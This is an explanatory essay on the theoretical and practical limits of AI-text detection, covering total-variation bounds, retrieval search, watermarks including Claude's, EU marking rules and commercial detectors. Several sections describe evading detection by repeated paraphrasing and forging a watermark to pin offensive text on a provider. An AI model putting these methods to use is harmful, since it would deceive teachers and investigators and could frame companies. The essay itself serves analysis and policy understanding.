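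Their measure of distance is total variation (TV), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. The texts a detector flags at a given threshold form one such set, so the share of machine texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV.

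This limits the whole curve from which AUROC is calculated. If a detector wrongly flags a share x of human texts, it can catch at most x + TV of the machine texts, and never more than all of them. The area under that ceiling gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a 1% false-positive rate, no detector could catch more than 21% of the machine text. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even when the two distributions differ a great deal, the best possible detector can therefore fall short of the accuracy a school might want before accusing a student.

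The theorem is sound, though the paper that introduced it calls the result unsurprising. A detector's measured AUROC also implies a minimum TV distance. For example, the reversed result for GPT-OSS-20B, an AUROC of 97.16%, requires a TV of at least 0.76. A low AUROC implies much less, since the detector may have missed the difference.

### Do better models write more like people?

The weaker step in the argument is the claim that better models reduce the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and acknowledge that it is hard to test, because there are too many possible passages to estimate the probability of each. They offer two experiments as evidence for it.

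In one experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues trained small neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 artificial three-token sequences, in which each token depended only on the one before. The sequences were simple enough for them to calculate the exact total variation distance (TV) between each network's output and the true distribution. This distance fell as the networks grew.

The other compares the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, a collection of web pages. To make the calculation manageable, Sadasivan and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. The estimated TV fell as model size increased at every sequence length they tried.

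Both experiments make it plausible that a larger model comes closer to a body of text when its only task is to imitate that text. They are weaker evidence about passages of several hundred words from a modern chat model. Sorting tokens into five groups also discards most of the differences between texts. Apart from sampling error, this can only reduce TV, so the GPT-2 estimates are lower bounds, and they could fall even if the true TV did not.

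Mitchell and colleagues objected that DetectGPT's AUROC stayed high on the largest public models, which suggested that total variation distance (TV) may not depend strongly on a model's size or ability. By the theorem, an AUROC of 0.83 requires a TV of at least 0.42, so text from GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 was still far from indistinguishable from human text. But a high AUROC at one time doesn't rule out a downward trend, and DetectGPT did worse on these models than on smaller ones.

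The 2026 results support the objection more strongly. CPD's AUROC of about 95% on Qwen2.5-72B implies a TV of at least 0.68 between that model's text and the human text in GEN. CPD was more accurate on the larger model in the Gemma and GPT-OSS families and less accurate on it in the Qwen and Llama families, so its accuracy did not consistently decline with size. These figures apply only to GEN's prompts and human writers, and TV counts every difference, including trivial ones such as length and layout. Even so, models far more capable than GPT-2 produce text that is easy to distinguish from human text with the right score.

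Mitchell and colleagues also suggested that training on human feedback might weaken any link between a model's ability and how human its text seems, since the goal is no longer to imitate human writing. Consistent with this, the base-model study found that chat training made models more useful as assistants but made their text easier to recognise. A little more training on ordinary web text undid much of this effect. Sadasivan and colleagues had already noted that an adversary could train a model to imitate a particular group of people. The distance between human and machine text probably depends less on a model's general ability than on whether someone has trained it to sound human.

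### More samples and stored outputs

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but consider its conclusion too pessimistic, because an investigator often has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can collect many of its posts. If all n posts come from the same source and are independent of each other, the total variation distance between n human posts and n machine posts rises quickly toward 1:

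TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, a measure of difference that is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and o(n) is a remainder that becomes small relative to n. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single post. Halving δ therefore requires about four times as many posts.

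Coin tosses show why more samples help. Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 60%, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. A single toss gives almost no evidence of which coin someone used. With 100 tosses of each, the biased coin produces more heads than the fair one in roughly 92% of comparisons. This works only if each toss is new, because reporting one toss 100 times adds no evidence.

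Chakraborty and colleagues assume for simplicity in this calculation that samples are independent, though they also derive a bound for dependent samples. Posts on unrelated subjects may be fairly close to independent, but the sentences of one essay are not, because they share a subject and each follows from the last. Posts by the same person also share that person's habits. If someone's normal style resembles machine text, 100 posts repeat the same misleading evidence, and a detector that treats them as independent will become more confident in a wrongful flag. The calculation also assumes a single source, so the test doesn't fit an account that mixes human and machine posts.

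The calculation also describes only the best possible detector, so an actual detector may not improve with more text. When Tang and colleagues went from scoring the first 64 tokens of passages from GEN to scoring the first 256, CPD's AUROC rose from 80% to 95%, but Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 61% to 54%.

The argument from multiple samples does not change the original bound for a single passage. It uses the same inequality, but measures the distance between collections of texts instead of individual texts. This makes it useful to someone investigating a large network of accounts, but much less useful to a teacher with one essay.

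Krishna and colleagues reply that a provider could detect its model's text by searching its stored outputs for a match, however human the text sounded. They say that this "directly contradicts" the impossibility result, but also that the proof doesn't apply to their method. The second description is more accurate, because the theorem covers detectors that score a passage from its text alone. A search also uses a record of what the model generated, so it could identify a passage even if people and the model were equally likely to write it.

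A watermark avoids the problem differently, by changing the model's word choices so that its output is further from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the TV for watermarked text can be high enough to bring the upper bound on AUROC close to 1. Neither method works well on very short outputs, because a person could easily write the same sentence independently and a few words can't show much of a statistical pattern.

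## From detecting AI text to recording its provenance

DetectGPT infers a passage's origin from its wording alone. Retrieval detection instead compares the passage with stored model outputs, and watermark detection looks for a mark added when the text was generated. This kind of evidence is called provenance, and it exists only if the company that runs the model created it.

### What a flag is worth

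Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text. It flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays. If it also catches 70.3% of the AI-written essays, as DetectGPT did with unaltered GPT-2 XL text, about 89% of its flags are correct. If the students paraphrase those essays with DIPPER and the detection rate falls to 4.6%, the detector catches about five of them. It still flags the same 9 human-written essays, so only about 34% of its flags are correct and most of the flagged students are innocent.

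Knowing that an essay passed isn't much more informative. If the detector catches 4.6% of AI-written essays, 9.7% of the essays it passes are AI-written, compared with 10% of all the essays. If it catches 70.3%, about 3% of the essays it passes are AI-written.

These results also depend on how common AI writing is, which a school rarely knows. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays and nobody paraphrased them, a detector with the better detection rate would correctly flag about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 10 human-written essays.

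### Searching stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues designed retrieval detection as a defence against paraphrasers such as their own. The provider stores every output of its model. When someone submits a passage, the provider looks for the stored output closest in meaning, using a similarity model such as P-SP. It can also search with BM25, which scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. If the best match scores above a threshold, the provider reports that its model probably generated the passage.

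Because a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, the search can still find the original. Krishna and colleagues tested this on a database of 15 million outputs from a version of T5. At a 1% false-positive rate, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrases based on a collection of books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia. A popular chatbot produces far more outputs than that, and an unrelated human text is more likely to resemble something in a larger database. The provider would then have to raise the threshold for a match, which would let more paraphrases through.

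Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, up to five rounds cut the search's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. Some of that drop probably reflects changes in meaning. After one round, human raters gave 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content, and after five rounds the share fell to 61%. That loss may matter more to a student who needs the facts to stay right than to a spammer.

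Retrieval also covers only the provider's own model, so if someone runs an open model on their own computer, the provider has no record of the text to search. Storing users' conversations is a privacy risk too. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines on the EU's marking rules, advises providers not to process information about who created a text when marking or detecting it, and to delete other personal data once it is no longer needed for detection. That advice would be hard to follow while keeping years of conversations searchable.

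A search can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose a student writes an essay and a classmate asks a chatbot to reword it. The provider stores the reworded version, so a later search for the student's essay finds a close match, even though the essay came first. Storing prompts along with outputs might reveal this, because the essay would match the classmate's prompt even better, but the provider would then hold still more private text.

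### A watermark in the word choices

The 2023 paraphrasing tests used the watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, a pseudo-random generator uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green tokens. A detector with the same generator can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a passage.

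Human writers don't know the lists, so they use green tokens only about as often as chance would predict. The test measures how far a passage exceeds that number:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, a 100-token human passage should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. A passage with 70 green tokens has a z of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 human passages would reach by chance.

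If a paraphraser rewords the passage and 58 of its 100 tokens are green, z falls to 1.6. About 5% of human passages would score at least that high, so a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate would miss the passage. The paraphraser doesn't have to replace every green token, because changing one token also changes the green list for the next one. But it must be a model without the same watermark, or the new words would carry the mark too.

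Krishna and colleagues ran this watermark through the same DIPPER settings as DetectGPT. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives.

| DIPPER setting | GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia prompts | GPT-2 XL, long answers | OPT-13B, Wikipedia prompts | OPT-13B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrasing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Word change 20 | 97.1% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
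| Word change 40 | 85.8% | 90.7% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| Word change 60 | 68.9% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| Word change 60, reordering 60 | 57.2% | 55.8% | 52.8% | 51.4% |

At its strongest setting, paraphrasing prevents detection of nearly half the watermarked text, but it weakens watermark detection far less than it weakens DetectGPT. Unlike DetectGPT, watermark detection also works almost as well on text from OPT-13B as on text from GPT-2 XL.

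*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports that repeated paraphrasing reduced the watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% on news passages of about 300 tokens.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues were more optimistic in a second 2023 paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They found that paraphrases tend to keep fragments of the original, so longer texts give the detector more evidence. After people had heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, with a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 human texts. In the invented example, lengthening the passage from 100 to 400 tokens, with 58% of them green in both cases, raises z from 1.6 to 3.2, which fewer than 1 in 1,000 human passages would reach.

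The two findings are compatible. Each round of paraphrasing reduces the surplus of green tokens, and if the surplus halves, the detector needs four times as much text. A long report may still contain enough, but a teacher checking a 300-token answer has no more text to test.

An attacker can also forge a watermark by querying a watermarked model many times to learn which words it favours, then writing a passage that tests positive. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* demonstrated this attack and suggested that someone could use it to make offensive text look like a company's output.

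### The European marking rules

Watermarks do little to prevent misuse if people can switch to an equally good model without one. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

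A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply, and European Commission officials and the AI Board have confirmed that providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Under the Code, most kinds of content need at least two types of mark, but plain text needs only one because it can't carry metadata (information attached to a file). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words), while logging outputs is optional. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that logging suits text better than audio or images, but isn't sufficient on its own.

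The European Commission guidelines exempt grammar correction, translation and source code from marking, but require marks on summaries and on paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. If someone uses a commercial chatbot to paraphrase a passage and evade detection, the rewrite may remove the first model's watermark but should carry the chatbot's own. Running DIPPER at home adds no new mark. Open models are a gap more generally, because whoever runs one controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

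By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code, 103 of them to the section on marking and detection. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed that section. Signing is a commitment and doesn't show that a company already marks its text. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to implement the text requirement. OpenAI tells customers that its content carries signals such as signed metadata or SynthID watermarks, and it offers a public checking page and a programming interface. SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, covers images as well as text, so OpenAI's statement alone doesn't show that ChatGPT's prose is marked.

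Access to detection is also uneven. The Code generally requires free detection tools, but PLMJ notes that the Code restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detection for free-form text, to specialists. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a signal showing which one to use. Until then, someone with a passage of unknown origin may have to check it with each provider separately.

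### What Claude's watermark can show

Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August 2026. The company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. When several next words would serve equally well, a language model normally picks one using a random number. SynthID-Text instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words. After "The weather today was cold and", Claude might still choose either "overcast" or "grey", depending on the context. Someone with the key can check whether a long series of choices matches what the key would have produced.

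Anthropic's method changes only the source of the randomness, unlike a green list, which makes some words more likely than they would otherwise be. DeepMind tested the effect of watermarking on quality by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and comparing users' ratings, and found no statistically significant difference.

The watermark can only be embedded where more than one next word would be suitable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so that word can't provide evidence of the watermark. Factual passages and code therefore contain less of the watermark than other text, and a proofread essay may contain too little to detect. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark but expects some of it to remain after light editing. It gives no detection rates for paraphrased text, and the 2023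 results can't be used instead because they come from a different watermark on much older models.

A detected watermark indicates that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. For example, if a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the essay carries the watermark. EU rules don't require a mark on translations, but Claude's translations have one anyway. A school that treated the mark as proof of cheating would be wrong about whose ideas they were, though the student might have broken a rule against AI translation.

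A missing mark is harder to interpret. The text could come from another company's model, since Anthropic's key detects only Claude's watermark. It could also come from an unmarked version of Claude, be too short for the mark to be detected, or have lost the mark through paraphrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how they choose words. A missing mark is mainly useful as evidence against a narrow claim, such as that a current Claude model wrote a long, ordinary essay that nobody altered, and it is very weak evidence that a person wrote the essay.

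Few people can run the check themselves because Anthropic's detector is in private preview. It is open to eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as selected businesses. A student contesting an accusation may not be able to apply for access, even though their university can.

### Trained detectors without a mark

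For text without a detectable mark, the wording is still the main evidence. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the EU Code leaves it optional to detect content stripped of its marks, because the methods aren't yet mature enough. This may be too pessimistic about the best commercial text detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open RoBERTa detector. One of the three, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both missed AI text and wrongly flagged human text, even when a commercial rewriting tool had altered the AI text.

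Error rates that low would greatly change the results in the school example. A hypothetical detector that caught 99% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human text would give 99 correct flags and about one wrongful one. OpenAI's classifier, which reportedly caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, would give 26 correct flags and 81 wrongful ones, so its withdrawal in July 2023 is little evidence about Pangram's reliability.

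Pangram's results don't show how well other products work. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven detectors on essays that non-native writers wrote for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-generated. A detector with this problem could still have a low overall error rate if the test included few such writers, so a school would need to know how the detector performs on students like its own.

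Even Pangram tended to rate base-model text as human in the 2026 study. A trained detector also can't show whether the ideas or the first draft came from the student, since the phrasing it detects may have come from a rewriting tool.
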